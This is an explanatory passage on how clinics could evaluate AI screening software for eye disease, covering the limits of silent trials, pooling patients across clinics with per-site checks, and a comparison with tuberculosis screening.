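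For the eye program, a shortage of specialists could be a bigger obstacle than time. Someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for each of the 500 people, and the clinic wants the program because it has nobody who can. Specialists elsewhere could grade the photographs. They should do so quickly, because people with treatable disease would otherwise be left waiting during the trial while nobody read the program's warnings.

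Because its results are hidden, a silent trial also cannot show whether staff would follow the advice or whether the clinic could cope with the referrals. Nor can it show whether a recommended treatment is better than the one patients received, since nobody gives the recommended treatment.

Clinics can share the work. Ten similar clinics that each saw 20 people a day could screen 500 people in less than three days, and one group of specialists could grade all the photographs. The European Union helps fund TEF-Health, a network where companies can test medical AI in hospitals and laboratories. The Kenyan hospitals that pooled their records show that a network in a poorer country can collect data in a similar way.

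Pooling can hide a failure at one clinic, because each of the ten clinics would contribute only about five people with the disease. If a faulty camera caused the program to miss three of one clinic's five cases, the combined sensitivity would barely change. A shared test would therefore need a small check at each site, such as counting unusable photographs and comparing the share of people flagged.

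Tuberculosis screening already divides the work roughly this way, since WHO evaluates the software centrally and programmes such as the one in Manila set their own thresholds. A national regulator could require a similarly small local check before a clinic relies on a new model, and leave the larger, more expensive studies to shared sites.
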